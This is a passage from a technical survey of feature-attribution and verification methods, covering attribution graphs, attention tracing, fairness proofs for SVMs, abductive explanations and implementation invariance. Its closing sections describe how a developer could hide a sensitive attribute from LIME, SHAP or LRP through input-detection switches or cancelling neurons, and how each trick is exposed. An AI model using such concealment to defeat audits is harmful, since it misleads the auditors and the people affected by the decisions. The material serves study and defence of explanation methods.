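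Later transcoders have scored higher, though on different models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder use more of its active units in layers that need them. This raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with using a fixed number per layer.

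A graph can have a high replacement score without being a useful explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs directly from neurons, using relevance patching. Keeping every neuron gives a perfect replacement score of 1 because nothing has been replaced, but the resulting graph is too large and hard to interpret to explain much.

Average scores also hide prompts where the method fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

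### Explaining attention

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out another part of the calculation. In the softmax example, this method would assign no influence to the key, although changing the key halves the score.

Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts where this makes the graph useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the attention heads selected that word.

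Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this step. Before softmax, the match between a query and a key is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of interpretable units, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\,(u_i^\top W\, v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

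Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of units at the two tokens, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their vectors, and $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. The formula assigns the whole of a product such as $x_1x_2$ to the pair of factors, which avoids an arbitrary split between them but produces many terms. With 100 active units at each token, there are 10,000 pairs.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, which identifies the heads whose matches need explaining. For the "Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded both to the earlier word being a name and to its being the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the units for "name of an aunt or uncle" in those heads' keys, the model predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

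The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of all the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when some heads stop selecting "Sally", later heads compensate. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes. Such compensation also affects activation patching, because a component can seem unimportant when another takes over its role.

The extended method explains each match separately, but attention weights also depend on competition between tokens. A token may get a high weight because the alternatives match poorly, and finding out why they do still takes manual inspection. To separate the contributions of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with units that describe the residual stream at each layer. This change makes the effects that pass through MLP layers nonlinear, and it may make the graph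 specific to a single prompt. Error nodes also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads selected the option that units had marked as correct, but error nodes obscured how the model had identified that option as correct.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides matches into interpretable parts and calculates how much of each match remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to use fewer attention connections. In GPT-2, accounting for 90% of the attributed effect then required 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original.

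### Showing the error or leaving it out

AFI and attribution graphs both describe a nonlinear calculation as a linear part plus an error. AFI ranks features by the linear part alone. For the score $x_1x_2$, it assigns zero to both features, so a user would conclude that neither matters. An attribution graph also shows its errors, so a user can see when much of the output comes from an unexplained source.

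Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs, using a graph of interpretable units and error nodes, which represent the part of the model's activations that the units don't capture. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

The ranking of tokens can still be unreliable when the error nodes are visible. An error node has no inputs, so any influence that a token has through it is missing from that token's total. In the small graph above, 37% of the influence on the output can't be traced to any token. If one token accounts for 40% and another for 23%, the missing share could reverse their order.

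A RAF's error term limits how far the score can be from the linear formula at any input in the region, but it doesn't show which step caused the error. An error node belongs to a specific layer and token, so it shows where the explanation fails, but its value is exact for only one prompt and sets no limit for any other.

Both linear descriptions can be unreliable far from the inputs used to compute them. A RAF has no guarantees outside its region. For an attribution graph, changing a single word in the prompt can alter the attention weights, active units and errors, so each new prompt needs a new graph.

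Even on the same prompt, a graph may not predict the effect of changing an internal value. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in the replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew substantially over later layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction.

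## What can an abstract computation prove about features?

AFI can misjudge a feature because it ignores the RAF's error term. SAVer includes the error term when it checks whether every possible score in a region is on the same side of the threshold, so its proofs are reliable. A successful proof shows that the features don't matter to a prediction as long as they stay within the region, but they may not matter even if the proof fails.

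### Individual fairness

Individual fairness, a principle proposed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires a classifier to treat similar people alike. Group fairness compares outcomes between groups, such as the loan approval rates of men and women. According to *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), most work on proving fairness has concerned group fairness.

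Pal and colleagues call an SVM fair on a person if everyone similar to that person gets the same label. They use three definitions of "similar":

- **Noise:** numerical features differ by at most 5% of their range.
- **Category:** only a sensitive attribute differs, which is gender for Adult and German and race for Compas.
- **Combined:** both kinds of difference can occur.

The paper's formula for the combined definition joins the noise and category definitions with "or", but its results are consistent with making both kinds of change at once. For the German polynomial SVM, SAVer proved fairness for 78.5% of people under noise and 76% under category changes. At least 54.5% must therefore have passed both tests, but SAVer proved combined fairness for only 10%.

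A classifier that gives everyone the same label is perfectly fair by all three definitions. On Adult it could be right 75% of the time, because only a quarter of the people earn more than $50,000. Pal and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Balanced accuracy is 50% for such a classifier and between 72% and 77% for their Adult SVMs.

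A proof of fairness covers only the input changes that the fairness definition includes. The Adult dataset also records occupation and marital status, which stay fixed when gender changes, so an SVM could pass the test and still disadvantage women through those features.

### An exact description of categories

The usual encoding of categories, with one feature each for red, green and blue, is called one-hot encoding. Intervals and RAFs can't express its rule that exactly one feature equals 1. The symbolic description that Pal and colleagues added to SAVer, the one-hot domain, stores two values for each position. The first applies when the category is not the chosen one, and the second when it is. The set containing red and green becomes

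$$\big((0, 1),\ (0, 1),\ (0, \bot)\big)$$

where $\bot$ means that blue is impossible. To recover a code, choose one position, take its second value, and take the first value everywhere else. This gives (1, 0, 0) for red, (0, 1, 0) for green and nothing else.

The description stays exact when a function acts on each position separately. For $f(x) = x^2 - 3x + 1$, the values are $f(0) = 1$ and $f(1) = -1$, so the pairs become (1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, $\bot$). Interval arithmetic gives the first two positions a range of −2 to 2, which is too wide because reaching −2 would require the same feature to be 0 in $x^2$ and 1 in $-3x$.

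SAVer uses RAFs for the numerical features and these pairs for the categorical ones, then adds the results. In an example from the paper, the numerical part is $1 + \epsilon_1 + 1.5\epsilon_2 + 0.5\epsilon_r$, which ranges from −2 to 4. The categorical part consists of the pairs (2, −1), (3, $\bot$) and (3, 2), which SAVer turns into the intervals [−1, 2], [3, 3] and [2, 3]. Adding these intervals to the numerical range gives a total between 2 and 12, so the label is always positive.

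Converting the pairs to intervals discards the rule that exactly one category applies. The two possible codes contribute $-1 + 3 + 3 = 5$ and $2 + 3 + 2 = 7$, so adding these totals directly would give a tighter range of 3 to 11.

The pairs contain no noise symbols, so AFI's definition gives a categorical feature no coefficient of its own. One possible substitute is half the gap between the feature's largest and smallest total contributions. Here that is $(7 - 5)/2 = 1$, the same as the first numerical feature's importance. When Pal and colleagues compared AFI with PFI on the German data, they used only the 10 of the 56 features that are not part of a one-hot code.

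### How many people can SAVer prove fair?

The table gives the percentage of people in each test set for whom SAVer proved combined fairness. The last column gives the percentage for whom a search found no counterexample, meaning a similar person with a different label. The true percentage for whom combined fairness holds must lie between the values in the last two columns.

| SVM | Intervals | RAF | RAF with one-hot domain | No counterexample found |
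|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Adult, RBF | 0.0 | 37.2 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Adult, polynomial | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 89.5 |
| Compas, linear | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Compas, RBF | 1.0 | 66.9 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| Compas, polynomial | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 71.4 |
| German, linear | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| German, RBF | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| German, polynomial | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 76.0 |

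The one-hot domain made the largest difference for the Adult RBF SVM, raising the proved share from 37.2% to 95.4%. That equals the upper limit, so the true share would be exactly 95.4%. (Another table in the paper prints 92.2% for the same result.)

The one-hot domain didn't help with polynomial kernels. Even when only gender changed, SAVer proved the label stable for just 0.5% of people with the Adult polynomial SVM. There are only two inputs to check per person, so running the SVM on both would settle the question exactly. A similar approach could handle numerical noise, with one RAF calculation for each gender. The one-hot domain is more useful when several categorical features can change at once. Three features with five values each have 125 combinations, but the one-hot domain describes them with 15 pairs.

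### Searching for counterexamples

When SAVer can't prove fairness, Pal and colleagues use the signs of the RAF's coefficients to look for a counterexample:

1. Compute the RAF for the region.
2. If the person's label is negative, look for a high score by moving each feature to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. If the label is positive, do the reverse.
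3. Run the SVM on the resulting corner of the region. If the label differs, the search is over.
4. Otherwise, cut the region in half along the feature with the highest AFI, and repeat on both halves until a time limit.

A region with 20 features has over a million corners, but the coefficients make it unnecessary to test them all. For a linear SVM, the chosen corner has the most extreme score in the region, so if its label is unchanged, no counterexample exists. This is why the bounds for linear SVMs agree. The upper limits in the table come from testing one corner per person, which found counterexamples for 48 of 200 people with the German polynomial SVM.

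Pal and colleagues illustrate the search with the parabola example, whose score is $2x_1^2 + 2(2+\sqrt2)x_2 + 1$. The first region extends 0.5 in each direction from (0.5, −0.5), where the score is −1.91. The AFI values are $(1,\ 2+\sqrt2)$ and both coefficients are positive, so the search tries the corner where both features are largest, (1, 0). The score there is 3, so this point is a counterexample.

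In the second region, the search has to cut along $x_1$ to find the counterexample at (0, −0.29), but under its rule it always cuts along $x_2$. The AFI values are (0, 1), not (0, 0.5) as printed in the paper.

Placing features with a zero coefficient at their midpoints in step 2 would avoid the problem here. The first candidate would then be (0, −0.29), where the score is −1. But this wouldn't help if the counterexamples were away from the midpoint, so the search should also sometimes cut features with low AFI.

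### ReLU networks

The same kind of calculation works for neural networks. Weighted sums of affine forms are exact, so only the ReLUs need approximating. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the standard rule. (A zonotope is the set of points that several affine forms with shared noise symbols can describe.) If the value $x$ entering a ReLU ranges from $l$ to $u$, there are three cases:

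- If $l \ge 0$, the output is $x$.
- If $u \le 0$, the output is 0.
- If $l < 0 < u$, the output is $\lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}$$

The slope $\lambda$ is that of the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the new noise symbol covers the error. For $x = \epsilon$, which ranges from −1 to 1, the rule gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.25$. The output is therefore $0.25 + 0.5\epsilon$, plus or minus 0.25, which ranges from −0.5 to 1 even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

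Taking the coefficients as importances extends AFI's definition to networks. A small network from Athavale and colleagues computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with both features between 0 and 1. The first ReLU is always active. The value entering the second ranges from −1 to 1, so the rule gives

$$1.25 + 0.75\epsilon_1 + 0.25\epsilon_2 + 0.25\epsilon_3$$

Here the coefficients are sensible. Moving $x_1$ across its range raises the score by 2 when $x_2 = 0$ and by 1 when $x_2 = 1$, and half the average increase is 0.75. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives 0.25. Athavale and colleagues give a larger error of 0.5, which widens the range but does not change either importance.

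The absolute value function shows how this can fail. A network can compute it as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, the ReLUs' outputs are $0.25 + 0.5\epsilon$ and $0.25 - 0.5\epsilon$, each plus or minus 0.25. Their sum is 0.5, plus or minus 0.5. The $\epsilon$ terms cancel, so $x$ gets no importance even though it is the network's only input. The output range of 0 to 1 is already exact, so tighter bounds wouldn't help. If $x$ ranges only from 0 to 1, neither ReLU needs approximating and $x$ gets an importance of 0.5.

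Several tools use bounds like these to prove properties of networks. LCIFR, described in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, proves individual fairness by treating it as stability around each input. Fairify divides the problem into smaller ones and removes neurons to make each easier.

Proving stability for every possible input is much harder than proving it for a list of test inputs, because the proof must compare two runs when neither input is fixed. Most classifiers also can't give every pair of similar inputs the same label, because two inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Athavale and colleagues therefore require two similar inputs to get the same label only if the network is confident about both. They proved this kind of property for networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, while the previous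 best method could handle only 15 ReLUs in total. Tools that check one input at a time can handle thousands of neurons.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

A verifier can also show which features are enough to guarantee a label. An abductive explanation is a set of features $S$ whose current values fix the label, whatever the other features do within an allowed region $\Omega$:

$$\text{for all } x' \in \Omega:\quad x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{label}(x') = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

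The earlier linear score $-0.8x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.05$ at (0.0526, 0.3) has the explanation $\{x_1\}$ because only $x_1$ can change the label by itself, but AFI ranks $x_2$ higher.

Abductive explanations also include features that AFI misses because their effects cancel. For the score $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), with both features between −1 and 1, the explanation must include both. For the score $|x| - 0.5$ at $x = 1$, it must include $x$, because moving $x$ to 0 changes the label.

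The set of all features is always an explanation, so researchers look for smaller ones. An explanation is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee, but a smaller one may exist. For the score $\max(x_1, \min(x_2, x_3)) - 0.5$ at (1, 1, 1), where each feature ranges from 0 to 1, both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ are minimal.

The standard algorithm finds a minimal explanation by removing features one at a time:

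1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature and ask a verifier whether the label can now change.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one test.

One test per feature is enough because freeing more features can only make the label easier to change. But an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the algorithm needs 784 tests, and an exact test of a large network can take a very long time.

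### Smaller networks that give valid proofs

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) save time by running most of the tests on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly across the allowed region, such as neurons whose outputs stay close to 1. The smaller network replaces the merged neurons' outputs with a range that covers them, so it produces a range for each class's score that includes the original network's score. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, the original network must give the same label throughout the region.

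For each feature, the procedure is:

1. Build a network with 10% of the original neurons, and test whether the feature can be freed.
2. If the proof succeeds, free the feature and move on to the next one.
3. If it fails, find an input that seems to change the label and run the original network on it.
4. If the original label changes too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise, split some merged neurons to add another 10% and test again.

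When testing later features, the procedure can start from the network size that last worked, because tests become harder as more features vary. If necessary, it returns to the original network.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified network with three inputs and two classes. Fixing the third input is enough to guarantee class 2. When all three hidden neurons are merged, however, the scores range from 4 to 28 for class 1 and from 17 to 59 for class 2, and the proof fails because these ranges overlap. When only two neurons are merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which do not overlap, so the proof succeeds.

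The tests used three image classifiers, including a digit classifier with several hidden layers of 200 neurons. The sizes in the table are the average number of pixels still fixed at the time limit, which was 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for everyday objects and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Time, original network only | Time, with merging | Size, original network only | Size, with merging |
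|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Given enough time, both methods reach the same explanation, so merging only improves speed. Even with merging, explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours.

The order of the tests affects the explanation's final size more. For digits, an average of 153 pixels stayed fixed when the pixels that least affect the output were tested first, compared with 231 when pixels were tested in image order. An ordinary importance measure can therefore help choose the order, and a mistake in the measure makes the explanation larger but not invalid.

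The size of an explanation also depends on how much the pixels are allowed to change. The main digit experiment allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering this limit to 0.007 reduced the average size from 153 to 59 pixels, and raising it to 0.012 increased the average to 219. A pixel outside the explanation might still change the label if it changed by more than the limit.

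Bassan and colleagues also checked two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient features by sampling inputs. For any dataset, at most 25% of these methods' explanations guaranteed the label within the allowed region. Anchors, which took about half a second per digit, aims to find features that preserve the label with high probability, a weaker goal than a guarantee.

### Freeing many features at once

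Testing features one after another is slow, but testing each separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsafe. In the saturation example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), either feature can fall to 0 without changing the score, but if both do, the score falls from 1 to 0.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this by adding up the features' possible effects. Let $f_c$ be the score of the predicted class and $f_i$ the score of another class. The verifier computes a linear upper bound on the difference between them:

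$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \le W^i \cdot x' + w^i$$

Let $b_i$ be the bound's value at the original input, and $c_{ij}$ the most that feature $j$ can raise it within the allowed region. All the features in a set $A$ can vary together without changing the label if, for every other class $i$,

$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0$$

Each class therefore has a budget of $-b_i$, and freeing a feature uses up part of it. Finding the largest set of features that fits every budget is hard when there are many classes, so FAME uses a greedy method. It calculates the largest share of any class's budget that each feature would use, and first chooses the feature for which this share is smallest.

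In an example from the paper, the budgets are 10 and 20:

| Feature | Cost to class 1 | Cost to class 2 | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME frees feature 3 and then feature 1, at a combined cost of 5 and 11. Also freeing feature 2 would raise the cost for class 1 to 12, which is over budget, so feature 2 stays fixed.

These quantities are closely related to AFI, since each is a slope times the distance a feature can move. A RAF could support the same test for an SVM, with the error term subtracted from the score at the centre of the region. For example, the two-feature SVM with a quadratic kernel and a bias of −3.5 has the RAF $3.5 + \epsilon_1 - 2\epsilon_2 + 1.125\epsilon_r$. Starting from the centre, features can vary without changing the class if their AFI values add up to less than $3.5 - 1.125 = 2.375$. The two features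 have AFI values of 1 and 2, so either can vary alone, but their sum is too large for the test to guarantee the class when both vary.

The explanation therefore keeps one feature fixed, although the true score is always positive and so neither feature needs fixing. More generally, over-approximation keeps abductive explanations valid but can make them too large. A successful proof also holds for the true scores, because they lie within the computed range. When a proof fails, the feature stays fixed, even if approximation error is the only cause.

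FAME reduces this error by working in rounds. The bounds are looser when many features can vary, so FAME first computes them assuming that at most $m$ features vary at once. It tries different values of $m$ and frees the largest set it can prove safe. It then recomputes the bounds, allowing up to $m$ more features to vary, and repeats until it can free no more. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually.

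Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an earlier tool that tests features in a fixed order with an exact verifier. They also ran VERIX+ on FAME's results to remove any features that FAME had kept unnecessarily. The table gives the average explanation size and then the time in seconds.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (13.9) | 225 (8.8) | 224 (13.7) |
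| Digits, convolutional | 160 (56.7) | 122 (5.6) | 114 (33.8) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56.2) | 333 (5.3) | 333 (9.3) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185.0) | 322 (7.4) | 322 (138.1) |

FAME was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. It could find smaller ones because a minimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest. The exact check removed very few features, which suggests that approximation error had little effect here. But these networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have just two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

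The error was much larger on ResNet-2B, a deeper network for images of 1,024 pixels. VERIX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on it. FAME freed only 5.5 pixels on average with a single round of bounds, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper gives a lower average of 241 for the complete procedure, although the extra tests should only free more pixels, possibly because the two averages cover different sets of images. More than half the pixels stayed fixed by either figure, and we can't tell how many of them the prediction needs without an exact verifier that can handle the network.

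## Should classifiers with identical outputs get identical importances?

Whether a set of features guarantees a label depends only on the function a classifier computes. Many importance measures also depend on how the classifier computes it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that how a network computes its function shouldn't affect the importances. They require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions (importances for one prediction).

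"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that classifiers with identical outputs should get identical importances, because attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't mention the implementation. Networks also often have more parameters than they need to represent a function, so training from different random starting points can produce different parameters but the same function. Any difference in importance between those networks would be an accident of training.

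Their counterexample to DeepLIFT and LRP is a pair of networks:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks compute the same function because the values entering their outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both scores are zero. The score is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

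In $f$, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule halves the contributions from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the inner ReLU reduces the first contribution to 2. The value entering the outer ReLU then rises from 0 to 1, as does the output, so the rule leaves the contributions at 2 and −1.

| Method | Importances in $f$ | Importances in $g$ |
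|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, no relevance for biases | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

LRP fails only in the version that leaves out biases. The basic rule assigns −1 to the bias in both networks and gives each input the same importance in both, because it matches gradient × input and the gradient depends only on the function. By the chain rule, multiplying slopes through the layers gives the same result however the calculation is divided into steps. DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of finite changes instead, so its result can depend on how the calculation is divided when several inputs feed into one step.

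AttnLRP's rule for products fails too, because its relevances depend on how the program groups the factors. You et al. apply it to $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the score is 24. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Yet in both programs, setting any one input to zero lowers the score by 24. Attention without a softmax is a product of three matrices, which a program can also group in either way. The two groupings gave different relevances in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

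*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) recommends first rewriting a network in a standard form, for example by merging consecutive linear steps. This removes some of the differences, but merging linear steps can't turn $f$ into $g$, because a ReLU separates those steps.

Two measures can each give identical importances to classifiers with identical outputs, yet give different importances from each other. Suppose a classifier's score is the smaller of its two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. At (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to $x_1$. SHAP, which averages over the orders in which features can be added, assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these methods somewhat subjective.

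### AFI also depends on the steps

The method in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* cubes $u = a_0 + \sum_i a_i\epsilon_i$ as $(u \cdot u)\cdot u$. This gives $\epsilon_i$ the coefficient $(3a_0^2 + s)\,a_i$ instead of $3a_0^2a_i$, the slope at the centre, where $s$ is the midpoint of the range of $(\sum_i a_i\epsilon_i)^2$. For $u = \epsilon$, $a_0 = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, so the cube's RAF is $0.5\epsilon + 0.5\epsilon_r$. AFI is 0.5, while the slope at the centre is zero. AFI is more useful here because the cube rises from −1 to 1 across the range.

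However, this extra term depends on the order of multiplication. For example, the score might be $x_1^2x_2$, with both features between −1 and 1. If the program computes $x_1 \cdot x_1$ first, the result has a constant term of 0.5, and multiplying by $x_2$ gives $x_2$ an AFI of 0.5. If it computes $x_1 \cdot x_2$ first, the whole product goes into the error term and both features get zero, even though $x_2$ alone determines the sign of any nonzero score.

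Two SVMs can also have identical scores and different AFI values. With the kernel $(x \cdot v)^3$, both of these compute $2x_1^3 + 6x_1x_2^2$:

- **SVM A** has support vectors (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, 1) with label −1, each with weight 1.
- **SVM B** has (1, 2) with label +1 and (−1, 2) with label −1, each with weight 0.25, and (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, each with weight 0.75.

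When both features range from −1 to 1, the AFI of $x_1$ is 4 in SVM A and 3 in SVM B. Adding $7x_3^3$ to both scores gives $x_3$ an AFI of 3.5, so $x_1$ ranks first in SVM A and second in SVM B.

Classifiers with identical scores can't get different AFI values if they use linear or degree-2 kernels, where AFI depends only on the slope at the centre. Nor can RBF SVMs with the same $\gamma$, because identical scores then require the same support vectors and weights.

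When AFI is extended to ReLU networks, classifiers with identical outputs can again get different importances. With $x_1$ between 0 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, the importances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.75 and 0.25 in $f$ but about 0.55 and 0.27 in $g$.

Importances computed directly from the weights are even easier to change without changing the classifier's outputs. The scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ are always equal, but Garson's formula gives each feature an importance of 0.5 in the first network and gives $x_1$ 0.09 and $x_2$ 0.91 in the second.

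PFI and LIME satisfy the requirement because they use only outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, as satisfying it.

### When the calculation is what matters

The case against invariance is that importances should reflect how a particular model reaches its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) notes that many tests of explanations assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This is false for ordinary programs, since one can multiply using a lookup table and another using long multiplication. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, while a calculator carries digits. Both get 95, but explanations of how they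 do it should differ.

Not every difference in the calculation is worth reporting, though. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete trace of a network's calculation always exists and proves that the input leads to the output. The trace is a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends invariance on similar grounds, because without it importances may describe unimportant details of the network's structure.

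One compromise is to ignore some differences in implementation but not others. Many different circuits can carry out the same high-level procedure, and one circuit can fit several descriptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats two interpretations as equivalent when the circuits that could implement them are approximately equivalent. Applying this definition still requires deciding which descriptions of a circuit to allow.

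The better view depends on the purpose. For auditing a classifier's decisions, invariance seems right. If two lenders' classifiers treat every possible applicant identically, they should both pass an audit or both fail, and a lender shouldn't be able to change the result by rewriting its software without changing its decisions.

Debugging often requires information about how a classifier computes its outputs. If an engineer saved memory by deleting every outgoing weight below 0.2 from the two networks used above for Garson's formula, the first network would be unaffected, but the second network's output would no longer depend on $x_1$. The engineer couldn't predict this difference from a measure that gives both networks the same importances.

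If two models give the same output on every input, their internals add nothing to predictions of how they will behave on new inputs. In practice, people usually know only that two models agree on a test set. If two features are equal throughout the data, a model with score $x_1$ and one with score $x_2$ agree on all of it but differ when the features differ. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't apply to this pair, and their weights show exactly where they will diverge.

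*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. In the example, a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so if it is also complete, meaning it orders every pair of features, it can't be faithful to both. Averaging the two models' importances produces a tie, which is stable but incomplete.

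### Hiding a feature

A developer may want to conceal that a classifier uses a sensitive attribute. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this because they query the classifier on artificial inputs, which it can detect and handle differently.

Suppose 19 columns of a loan application always match in real data. The classifier's score is a sensitive attribute $a$ when they match and a harmless feature $b$ when they don't, so every real applicant's score is $a$. SHAP fills in unknown values from other applicants, so the columns mismatch whenever some but not all of them are known. It therefore credits $a$ only when it adds $a$ before or after all 19 columns, which happens in a tenth of the possible orders. For an applicant with $a = b = 1$, if both features average zero in the data, SHAP gives 0.1 to $a$ and 0.9 to $b$. LIME varies the columns separately, so they mismatch in almost all the altered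 copies it makes of the applicant, and it also credits $b$.

A more realistic attack would train a second classifier to recognise artificial inputs. Someone reading the code might find the switch, but it would be harder to spot in a neural network. The gradient at a real applicant exposes the trick, since the slope is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Changing only the sensitive attribute of real applicants, as in Pal and colleagues' category test of fairness, also exposes it, without access to the internals. A symbolic run over a region where all 19 columns vary separately could miss the trick, because nearly every input in that region is artificial.

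Gradients have a different weakness, which is that they can be large for a feature that barely affects the score. In the score $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$, changing $x_2$ can never move the score by more than 0.02, but the slope in $x_2$ can reach 10, ten times the slope in $x_1$. A developer could add a term like this to draw attention to a harmless feature. Access to the internals doesn't solve this by itself, since the gradient is computed from them. Integrated gradients helps because it measures the effect of a larger change. With a reference of zero, it gives $x_2$ an importance of at most 0.01.

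Researchers have carried out similar attacks on trained models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, cite one that fine-tuned a model to make its saliency maps (heatmaps of importance over the input) unreliable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes another that trained models to copy an original model's decisions but produce different explanations.

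If a measure isn't invariant, an attacker may be able to change the importances without changing any outputs. For example, if a network computes $x_1 + x_2$ for positive inputs, an attacker could add two neurons that each compute $98x_2$, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. The two neurons cancel, so the output stays the same for every input. At (1, 1), the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions gives each feature a relevance of 1 before the change, but afterwards it gives $x_1$ 0.02 and $x_2$ 1.98. An inspector could find this pair by reading the weights, but an attacker could make the cancellation harder to find by spreading it over many neurons. If the measure is invariant, the attacker has to change the function somewhere to change the importances, and other tests could detect that.

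### Limits on what attributions can determine

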